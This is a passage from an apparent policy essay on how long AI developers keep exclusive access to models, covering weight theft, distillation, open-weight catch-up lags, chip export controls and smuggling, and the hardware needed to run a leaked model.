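Other differences favour the thief, who has to succeed only once. Bomb drawings could stay in a safe, but a commercial model has to run on thousands of chips, often in other companies' data centres, and each site needs a copy.

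Ord's inference probably applies to AI companies' ideas with little change, though even the low end of the range may be too long, since researchers take what they know with them when they change companies. The inference applies less well to weights, which don't leak gradually as ideas do. A government that made obtaining one developer's weights a top priority could well get them within two years, but a careful company might keep them from everyone else. Leaked ideas still shorten the exclusive period, because they help rivals build their own models sooner.

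Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that tight secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to deliberate and undermine the trust that rivals need to cooperate.

### Imitation

A rival can learn from a model without breaking in. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Fortune (2026) raises the question of where ordinary industry practice begins.

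Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with the model, Moonshot AI more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000. They mostly wanted examples of programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

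Other developers reported similar activity that month. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models.

Anthropic writes that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted, and uses this to argue for export controls on chips. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and it published no measurement of how much the exchanges improved any company's model.

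Distillation appears able to supplement a company's own training but not replace it. If each of the 16.5 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the total would be 33 billion tokens. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion, about 450 times as many, for the main training of its V3 model. But a small number of good examples can improve a model substantially. In early 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its own reasoning model, R1, to make much smaller models far better at mathematics.

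DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, but outsiders generally can't see all of Claude's. This is probably why Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning and why DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the steps behind finished answers.

Imitation also misses whatever the questions don't cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found these models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests showed that they had copied ChatGPT's confident style and barely improved on tasks that were rare in the training examples. The models were weak by today's standards, so a stronger imitator would probably learn more.

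Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's guardrails. A company collecting programming examples has no reason to collect refusals too. The guardrails do help in one respect, because if a hosted model refuses to discuss pathogens, an imitator gets no answers about them to train on.

Distillation can start as soon as outsiders can use a model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. A rival then has to train and test its own model, which probably takes weeks or months. A developer can delay distillation by keeping a model to itself or limiting it to a few customers, but that means giving up most of the revenue.

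### How soon rivals catch up

The most useful measure of independent development is how long it takes for a comparable open-weight model to appear, because once one does, keeping the original weights secret no longer keeps the ability from anyone. This delay also reflects the effects of distillation and leaked ideas, since the companies that Anthropic accused of distillation publish many of their models' weights.

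Epoch AI measures this delay with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it identified the best open-weight model available and the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The delay averaged four months, up from three months in the period January 2023 to October 2025.

"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. Requiring the open-weight model's main score to be higher raises the average lag to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (about 153, November 2025).

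Other estimates of the lag are mostly a little longer. AISI's estimate for hacking, four to seven months, combines two comparisons. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. On long attacks against simulated networks, it only matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

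Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent results, including one from a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares eight private benchmarks with nine public ones.

| What was measured | Delay |
|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Hacking, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
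| Furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do this more. CAISI, which tests models for the American government, also sees a substantial gap. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

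All these figures measure the time between releases, but a developer has a model to itself for some time before releasing it. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models. The periods are therefore a few months longer when counted from the end of training, and longer still for a model that the company holds back.

The delay can be much shorter between the leading closed developers. The two models that made the big jump in hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both appeared in April 2026. As far as the public knows, Anthropic was alone at that level for only weeks. This matters less for misuse, since OpenAI also guards its weights, but it means a thief can target whichever company is less secure.

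### Months or years?

Theft is the hardest of the three to put a date on, but it may not matter most. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of getting a given model's weights in any one year, and a comparable open-weight model appears after eight months. The chance that the thief gets there first is

1 − 0.5^(8/12) = 0.37.

Even with security that poor, the exclusive period would end more often because someone published an equally good model than because of theft. If the annual chance of theft is 20%, the chance that theft comes first falls to 14%. Better security is still worth paying for, since a theft in the first month would eliminate nearly the whole period, and the thief may be the government or group the developer most wanted to keep out.

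Keeping weights secret for a while can give defenders time to secure software. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before models of that strength spread. But a fix protects people only after they install it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 per attack.

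When a developer sells a model to the public, keeping the weights secret currently keeps comparable models out of others' hands for roughly four to ten months after release. If the developer first keeps the model to itself, the total might be a year or somewhat more. The period could be much longer if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, especially for groups that can't train a model themselves. It could be close to zero for a government that steals the weights early. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years even though the design leaked, mainly because the Soviet Union lacked fissile material. A developer whose weights never leak can expect its advantage to last well under half as long, because its rivals are already building their own models.

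## Can control of chips stop others from building a comparable model?

Rivals need chips to build their own models, and a government can hold up chip shipments. If that slows rivals enough, premise 4 is too pessimistic, because until a model's weights leak, scarce chips would limit the spread of AI roughly as scarce uranium limited the spread of the bomb.

The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Assume again that a chip from 2023 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. To finish such a run in three months (7.9 × 10⁶ seconds), a developer would need

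10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

### Chips compared with uranium

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest AI input to govern because it is detectable, excludable (an owner can keep others from using it), quantifiable and supplied by few companies. Uranium shares these properties, but not always to the same degree.

Chips are easier to detect than uranium when in use but harder to detect in transit. Running 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading model of 2023, takes about 45 megawatts including cooling. By Holdren's figures, centrifuges that enrich enough uranium for one bomb in a year need less than a tenth of a megawatt. A big data centre can also cover several football fields, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 of the largest kind existed in 2023. But some data centres might be underground or inside factories, and satellite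 photographs can't show what the computers are doing. Chips also give off no radiation, so the detectors that ports use to find uranium can't detect a chip in a suitcase.

Excluding people from chips is simple in principle, because two users can't use the same computing power at once and whoever holds the chips can disconnect anyone else. But people can use chips from another country. Someone who wants uranium for a bomb has to take delivery of it, while a company in Shanghai can train a model on rented chips in Malaysia by sending only data across a border.

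Chips are separate items with known specifications, so an inventory of them can be exact, whereas a large reprocessing plant can't measure its plutonium to within ten bombs' worth. But it is harder to say how many missing chips would matter. The IAEA's significant quantities have stayed the same for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. An equivalent figure for chips might be the 32,000 above, but better chips and training methods reduce it every year.

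Chips also go out of date. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that each generation is used to train leading models for roughly four years. A state that stops receiving new chips therefore falls behind, while a stock of enriched uranium stays useful.

### Where the chips come from

Design, the first step in making an AI chip, has become less concentrated since Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre chip designs at over 90%. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the chips it develops with Google. Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power equals that of 2 million H100s.

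The designer then pays a factory to print the circuits. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC did about 90% of this work for outside customers on the more advanced chips, and Samsung did the rest. The most advanced factories rely on ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A finished AI chip also needs stacks of fast memory beside the processor, called high-bandwidth memory, which only a handful of companies make.

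Nothing in the nuclear trade is as concentrated as parts of chipmaking. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Sastry and colleagues, while some steps in making chips have only one. General Groves's control of the world's uranium failed because prospectors found more of it. Control of extreme-ultraviolet machines can't fail that way because the machines have to be built.

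Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers new chips easier to track than those already sold, because few factories make them and a new way of making chips would probably take decades to mature. Barnett thinks the wide spread of existing chips might be impossible to reverse. The United States also doesn't own most of the chokepoints in chip production. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, so American controls work only as long as other governments cooperate.

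### The case for treating chips like enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Its main argument is that computing power largely determines what a model can do, and it cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its results on standard tests. Because the data span many orders of magnitude, the correlation is good evidence that enormous differences in compute matter, but weaker evidence about a rival with half as many chips as the leader.

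Under the proposal, sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Officials would also verify that old chips were scrapped, so that nobody could declare them broken and then sell them.

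The uranium comparison was meant for terrorist groups and small pariah states. For the United States and China, *Superintelligence Strategy* relies instead on the threat that each would sabotage an AI project it found too dangerous. American export controls are aimed mainly at China, a far harder target than terrorist groups or small pariah states.

The proposal looks strongest against a group like Aum Shinrikyo. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 32,000 chips for three months would cost about $140 million, which Aum might have been able to pay. But a cloud company would notice an order that large from an unknown customer, and the group would also need experienced engineers and money for failed attempts. For such groups, the important control is checking who rents the chips.

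### Ordinary uses

Klyman and Piliero's objection that AI has no line between civil and military use also applies to chips. A system that helps chemists design drugs could also help someone make neurotoxins on the same hardware. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that nuclear export controls work only because suppliers control something others can't get elsewhere, and that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium.

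Chip controls can avoid part of this problem by restricting quantities instead of uses. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing, and very few people need 32,000 AI chips. Klyman and Piliero accept that computing power is the one aspect of AI that governments can control. Nuclear technology doesn't divide perfectly by use either, since enrichment plants can serve both civilian and military purposes. Still, companies use huge clusters for ordinary business, such as answering chatbot users, so a limit on quantity also restricts a lot of harmless work, whereas withholding bomb-grade uranium does not.

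AI Frontiers makes another point that seems harder to answer. Even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms a country's position, but AI's value rises gradually with performance. A rival with too few chips for the best model can therefore build a slightly worse one and get most of the benefit. On the other hand, each chip withheld from that rival reduces its AI capability somewhat, whereas a state that already has enough uranium for its first bombs has passed the most important threshold.

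### Models that need less compute each year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, for example, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, which appeared five years earlier, but does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

Estimates of the yearly improvement vary widely. Barnett cites figures from 3× to 60×, meaning that a given ability needs between a third and a sixtieth as much compute a year later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also gets about 3×, but from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The 60× figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett's employer. It is based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. Epoch AI gives a best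 guess of 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

The spread is wide because developers rarely publish how much compute they used and the tests go out of date quickly. Models tuned to do well on tests also make progress look faster than it is.

The reply to this objection is that the leaders benefit from better methods too. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips keeps falling further behind the best models. That is reassuring if a government wants to stay ahead of a competitor, but not if it is worried about a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, because the compute needed for that ability falls no matter how far ahead the leaders are.

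Some of the improvement may also be out of reach for small developers. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most gains grow with scale like this, a group with few chips gets less from published methods than the headline rates suggest. But those experiments were tiny by current standards. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress comes from better data, including text written by other models, and small developers can use such data too.

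### China's own chips

AI Frontiers expects Chinese companies to learn to make advanced chips themselves, partly because export controls give them a reason to. They have already started. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of processors a year.

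Those are pieces of silicon, though, and China probably lacks enough high-bandwidth memory to turn them all into working AI chips. It also has to manage without ASML's best machines, which Sastry and colleagues think is possible but inefficient. Epoch AI considered Huawei's reported target of 400,000 chips for 2025 too low for leading-edge training, because many developers would share the chips, which tend to have defects.

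SMIC's capacity is projected to grow by less than 80% in two years, while the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5× a year. The comparison is rough because wafer counts leave out improvements in the chips, but it suggests that China will not close the gap this decade just by expanding production with its current technology. A breakthrough in lithography or memory would change that, and the controls make China more willing to fund one.

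### What American rules cover

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on Nvidia's H200, a faster version of the H100. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now consider each licence application individually instead of presuming that they will refuse it. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include testing in the United States, enough supply for American buyers, and checks on who will use the chips. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 still mainly used chips of the H200's generation.

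The rules also had gaps abroad. Chinese companies may have bought newer chips through subsidiaries in places like Malaysia after the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing system, according to Quartz (2026). A year later, BIS issued guidance saying that such sales had needed a licence since 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Renting computing power was a bigger gap, and in November 2026 the government moved to close it. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the site will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The rule treats linked data centres as a single data centre.

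Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the rate assumed above, 760 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips of similar speed in about two months, which would have taken about five months on 760. Under the rule, Chinese companies therefore cannot rent enough chips at one site to train a leading model without a licence, but they can still rent enough to reproduce older models such as V3 more slowly.

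The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes exemptions for American companies that file monthly reports and for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. The rule tightens checks on factories that make chips for designers in the newly restricted countries, and formally repeals the unenforced licensing system, including its control on weights.

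Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, so it is too early to know how well the rule works. Its success depends largely on what enforcers can prove suppliers knew about their customers' customers.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000, enough for nine training runs of the size calculated above. The range is wide because most successful smuggling goes undetected, but even the low end means that the controls failed to stop smuggling on a large scale.

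Trade records also support this. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Errors in customs data could explain part of the gap, but probably not $3 billion of it.

The best-known case involves both renting and suspected smuggling. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) recounts how Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials also suspect it of smuggling chips into China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia.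 No court has ruled on the suspicions, and the renting was widely regarded as a loophole before the November rule. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up supplies, and at 2.8 million by estimating what Chinese companies need. The second figure involves a lot of guesswork, so the close match may be luck. In principle, 2.7 million would be enough for more than 80 of the three-month runs at once, but many companies share the chips and use them for experiments and serving customers.

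Chinese developers have done well with the chips they have, probably helped by distillation, and their best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. But China still has far less total computing power. Broadcom's TPU shipments in a single quarter came to about three-quarters of China's entire estimated stock. The controls probably do more to limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many users they can serve than to stop China from training one very good model.

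### Counting and locating chips

Some tools for accounting for chips as inspectors account for uranium already exist. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and judges that governments could already use cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring and on-site inspections. Software can recognise AI training from its power and network use with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people trying to hide their training. A registry that identifies each chip and tracks it from factory to scrapyard would require some engineering but no new science. A bill before the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track chips.

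Chips could also help to show where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, the chip uses a secret key to reply, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must come from less than 300 km away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply to a server there. Its owner could lengthen the delay but not shorten it below that minimum. The method fails if a smuggler extracts the key from the chip and replies from a computer near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that could hold the key.

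Location checks would have helped against smuggling but not against Megaspeed's rental business, because rented chips stay where their owners say they are. Detecting a problem with rentals requires knowing who the customers are.

More ambitious mechanisms are years away. A meter on the chip could count its operations and report large training runs, and an off-switch could stop a chip whose licence had expired. The H100 has counters for its operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, not to resist tampering by a dishonest owner. Ansari reports that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Even if the compute needed for a given ability falls by only 3× a year, it would fall more than 400-fold in five and a half years, the shortest time in which secure versions could become common. Many governments would also refuse to depend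 on chips that another country could switch off.

Small clusters are the other weakness. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Kimi K3 is 280 times as large, so this method can't yet be used to get around the controls and train a leading model. If that changes, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or monitoring smaller ones, which would be more intrusive and involve far more owners.

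### Denial or delay

Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing power may decide when others get an ability, and not whether they do. A simple calculation gives an idea of how long the delay might be. If a rival has R times less compute than the leader, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the rival has to wait

log R / log g years.

If the United States stopped all chip smuggling and renting, China's computing power would roughly halve, by Grunewald's estimate, and R would double. The table shows how much longer China would then wait for a given ability, and how long a group with 1% of the leader's chips (about 320) would wait.

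| Yearly fall in compute needed | Extra wait if a rival's chips are halved | Wait with 1% of the leader's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (low end of Barnett's range) | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.6 months | 2.0 years |
| 60× (MIRI) | 2.0 months | 1.1 years |

These figures are based on the assumption that everyone learns the new methods at once and gains equally from them. A small group would wait longer than the table shows if large developers gain more, and less time if it can distil a better model.

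Even perfect enforcement of the chip controls would delay China rather than stop it, adding roughly two to eight months for each new ability to whatever delay the controls cause now. The extra time could still be useful to defenders.

Small groups and poor states face a delay of one to four years, which is closer to the effect that scarce uranium had on them. But they don't need to train a model if they can download one, and lately an open-weight model of similar ability has appeared within a year. Chip controls keep a dangerous ability from these groups and states only while every developer with enough chips keeps its weights private.

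## Can control of chips limit the use of a model that has leaked?

A thief who has a model's weights doesn't need the thousands of chips that trained it, but still needs chips to run it. This inference compute is the main physical input that governments could still withhold after a leak. Withholding it would make up for the leak only if running a model took a lot of chips, and measurements on published models show how many it takes.

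### What one copy needs

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026. It is the largest open-weight model in the world by number of parameters, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Moonshot made it by training Kimi K3 further, so both models have 2.8 trillion parameters, and measurements of K3 are a good guide to the cost of running K3.1 Pro.

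The chips have to hold all the weights in their own fast memory. The weights take up 2,800 gigabytes (GB) at 8 bits per parameter and 1,400 GB at 4 bits. The published K3 file, which mostly uses 4 bits, is 1,561 GB. The chips also need spare memory for the text they are processing.

Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 GB of memory, and manufacturers sell it in servers of eight, which have 2,304 GB in total. One server can therefore run the 4-bit version, while an 8-bit version would need two. Eight of the slightly older B200 chips fall about 25 GB short of holding even the 4-bit file, according to Spheron, a company that rents out chips.

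Anyone can look up what such a server costs. eSaiTech's *NVIDIA HGX B300 GPU Servers* lists one from $460,000, and Petronella's *NVIDIA HGX Platforms* from $499,642. Renting one starts at $40,228 a month in DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)*. The market rate in late November was higher, at $10.85 per chip per hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate a server costs

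8 × $10.85 = $86.80 an hour, or about $63,000 a month.

Umans, a small company that hosts open-weight models, measured how much text a server can produce and published the results in *Kimi K3 from day zero*. One B300 server handled 16 requests at once, each with 8,192 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. It produced 552 tokens per second, which is

552 × 3,600 ≈ 2.0 million tokens an hour,

or about 1.5 million words. When Umans pushed the server harder, it produced 907 tokens per second.

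Umans served K3 to customers on the day Moonshot published it, with no advance help from Moonshot. But Umans relied on free programs such as vLLM, whose developers had spent time preparing for K3's unusual design. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes a lot of new code written to support that design. Someone who stole an unpublished model might have to write such code alone.

### From one user to a state

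Asking a stolen model even one question takes a whole server, because all the weights have to be in memory before the model can produce a word. Users of a published model can share the cost of a server by buying access from a company that runs the model. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists 26 companies selling access to K3 in October 2026, the cheapest at $9 per million tokens of output. No reputable company would knowingly sell access to a stolen model, so chips are a bigger obstacle after a leak than after a release, although renting a server for eight hours costs only about $700.

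A criminal group might want to run 500 agents, and a state might want to run two million. Each agent is an instance of the model working through a long task, such as breaking into a company. The table shows what the group and the state would need if each server ran 16 agents at once.

| User | Agents at once | Chips | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | up to 16 | 8 | $63,000 |
| Criminal group | 500 | 256 | $2.0 million |
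| State | 2 million | 1 million | $7.9 billion |

The figure of 16 agents could be several times too high or too low. Umans handled 64 requests with two servers by having one read the requests and the other write the answers, which would halve the group's bill. *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理* (杨, 2026) reports that in October Nvidia engineers made K3 run 1.68 times as fast on the same chips. But agents on long tasks accumulate far more text than the requests in Umans's test. With one program, Umans could safely run only two long agent sessions on a pair of B200 servers, though with another program the same pair had enough memory for about 150.

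Money is a bigger obstacle for the criminal group than a shortage of chips. Two million dollars a month is a lot for most gangs, but a successful ransomware gang could pay it, and 256 chips is a small order for a big cloud company.

The state's million B300 chips are scarce. Each has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so together they equal about 2.5 million H100s, nearly as much as ChinaTalk estimates for all of China. The servers would cost at least $57 billion. At about 14 kilowatts each, they would draw 1.75 gigawatts, nearly the output of two large nuclear reactors, and they would be hard to hide.

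Chip controls can still limit how much a state uses a leaked model, and in one way they limit use more effectively than they limit training. A country with half as many chips as a rival can train the same model later, once the methods improve. If it steals the model instead, it can run only half as many agents as the rival from the first day, and it stays behind until it gets more chips or the model needs less computing power to run.

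### Chips are not used up

A bomb uses up its uranium in one explosion, but a server can keep running for years. At the rate Umans measured, one B300 server would produce about 70 billion tokens in four years. Its owner can also switch it from writing fraudulent emails to attacking networks by giving the model different instructions. Inspectors who know how much uranium a group has can calculate the most bombs it could build. Knowing how many servers it has would let them calculate how much it can do at once, but not what it will do or how much it will do in total.

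This difference also helps the authorities, because a leaked model can be misused only while a server is running it. Police who seize the server, or a cloud company that disconnects it, stop the misuse immediately. The thief may still have the file but has to find another server.

Controls on new sales don't affect chips that people already own. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists the H200 among the chips that have run K3 successfully, and Spheron describes a way to run it on H100s, which Nvidia began selling in 2022. At EconoTimes' prices, renting enough chips to run one copy would cost these amounts.

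| Chip | Chips needed | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32 | $94 |
| H200 | 16 | $110 |
| B200 | 16 | $152 |
| B300 | 8 | $87 |

The older chips would probably run K3 more slowly, because the work has to be split across several servers. Umans found that one B300 server outperformed two B200 servers, partly for this reason. Still, renting four-year-old chips costs almost the same per hour as renting the newest type in the table. Chips therefore remain useful to someone with stolen weights for longer than the four years or so that IFP estimates a generation is used to train leading models.

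Uranium lasts, as AI chips do, but governments hold and guard nearly all the weapons-grade stock. AI chips belong to thousands of companies and universities, many of which rent them to strangers.

### The same ability on less hardware

The hardware needed to run a model of a given ability keeps shrinking, as does the compute needed to train one. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, about a third less than it charged for K3 at launch 99 days earlier. K3.1 Pro scores about 55 on a composite index, compared with 44 for K3. These figures come from 虎嗅's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), which adds that DeepSeek and MiniMax were selling smaller, less capable models at one-sixteenth of K3.1 Pro's price during off-peak hours.

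Prices are an imperfect measure of hardware needs, because companies also cut them to win customers. *The Price of Progress* found a 3× yearly improvement. At that rate, work that takes 256 chips today would take about 10 in three years.

Chip prices are not falling in the same way. The H200's rental price rose 14.7% in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes. A thief may therefore need fewer chips each year but pay more for each.

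The hardware needed also depends heavily on the size of the model. *Serving a 754B MoE Model on a Single 8-GPU Node* (Yoneda, 2026) describes a server with eight B200s that served 90 users of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model about a quarter of K3's size. The same server can't load K3. A thief can reduce the hardware needed for a very large model by distilling it into a smaller one, though the smaller model will be somewhat less capable.

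Home computers can't run the largest models at a useful speed. The best gaming cards have 32 GB of memory, so just holding the K3 file would take 49 of them. But in August 2025, more than a year ago, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models able to fit on a single top gaming card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It also warned that the real lag may be longer than benchmarks suggest, because developers often tune small models to do well on tests.

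Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, predicted that this trend would weaken policies based on large, visible data centres, since small models with dangerous abilities would fall below their thresholds. The hardware needed for a given ability has shrunk, as Kembery expected, but the largest models have grown. Moonshot's largest model went from 1 trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion with K3, so the newest abilities still need a data-centre server when they first appear. Chip controls could therefore delay the use of a leaked model by people who have only home computers, probably by about a year.

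### Where a threshold would have to be

An international agreement to control the running of models would need a threshold number of chips at which owners must declare them, much as the IAEA has significant quantities for nuclear material. To cover a single running copy of K3, the threshold could be no higher than 32 H100s, which are enough to run the model.

But about 100 gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. Each RTX 4090, a leading gaming card of 2022, can do about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a third as many as an H100. A rule that covered the chips running one copy of K3 would therefore also cover a large gaming café whose computers had cards like these.

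Partly for this reason, Baker, Kulp and colleagues limit their proposals in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) to computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for months. Checking smaller uses could intrude on consumer hardware and would require more precise methods than inspectors have. They accept that this leaves a gap, because a leading model may be dangerous even when it runs on a small scale.

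The comparison with gaming cards somewhat understates the case for a threshold, because it counts only how fast the chips calculate. A hundred RTX 4090s have 2,400 GB of memory in total, enough to hold K3, but ordinary network cables connect them far more slowly than the links inside a server. A rule that counted only chips with very fast links could exempt gaming cafés, but it would still cover many small companies and laboratories, and it would encourage people to write software that works well over slow links.

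### What a cloud company could notice

A company that rents out chips knows who pays, how many chips they use, and how much power and data those chips consume. It usually doesn't know which model is running, because the customer controls the software. Many recent AI chips offer confidential computing, which encrypts the customer's data so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Baker and colleagues describe "a large leap" from finding a data centre to learning how its owner uses it.

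Running a private copy of a huge model isn't suspicious. When K3 came out, Google Cloud published instructions for running it on two to four rented machines.

The group with 500 agents would also be a tiny part of the market. At the rate Umans measured, its servers would read and write about 14 billion tokens a day. People's Daily Online puts China's use at more than 500 trillion a day, so the group's share of Chinese use alone would be about 0.003%.

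Baker and colleagues discuss power meters and other sensors that could show whether a data centre is doing more computing than its owner has declared. They expect small uses to fall within the margin of error. If the sensors in a data centre with 100,000 B300 chips are accurate to within 1%, the uncertainty is 1,000 chips, enough to run 125 copies of K3. Interviews with staff and rewards for whistleblowers would probably not help much, since only a few people need to know about one server.

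A cloud company is more likely to notice what the model does to others. If a rented server scans thousands of company networks, the provider can see the traffic and the victims may complain. Identity checks make it harder for a customer whose account is closed to open another. Attackers can hide some of this traffic by routing it through computers they have already broken into, and someone asking the model about pathogens produces no suspicious traffic.

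A thief can avoid cloud companies entirely by buying a server, which costs the same as renting one for 7 to 11 months. Sellers could check their customers too, but thousands of ordinary companies each buy a single server, so a thief's order might not stand out.

### Weights that only approved chips can run

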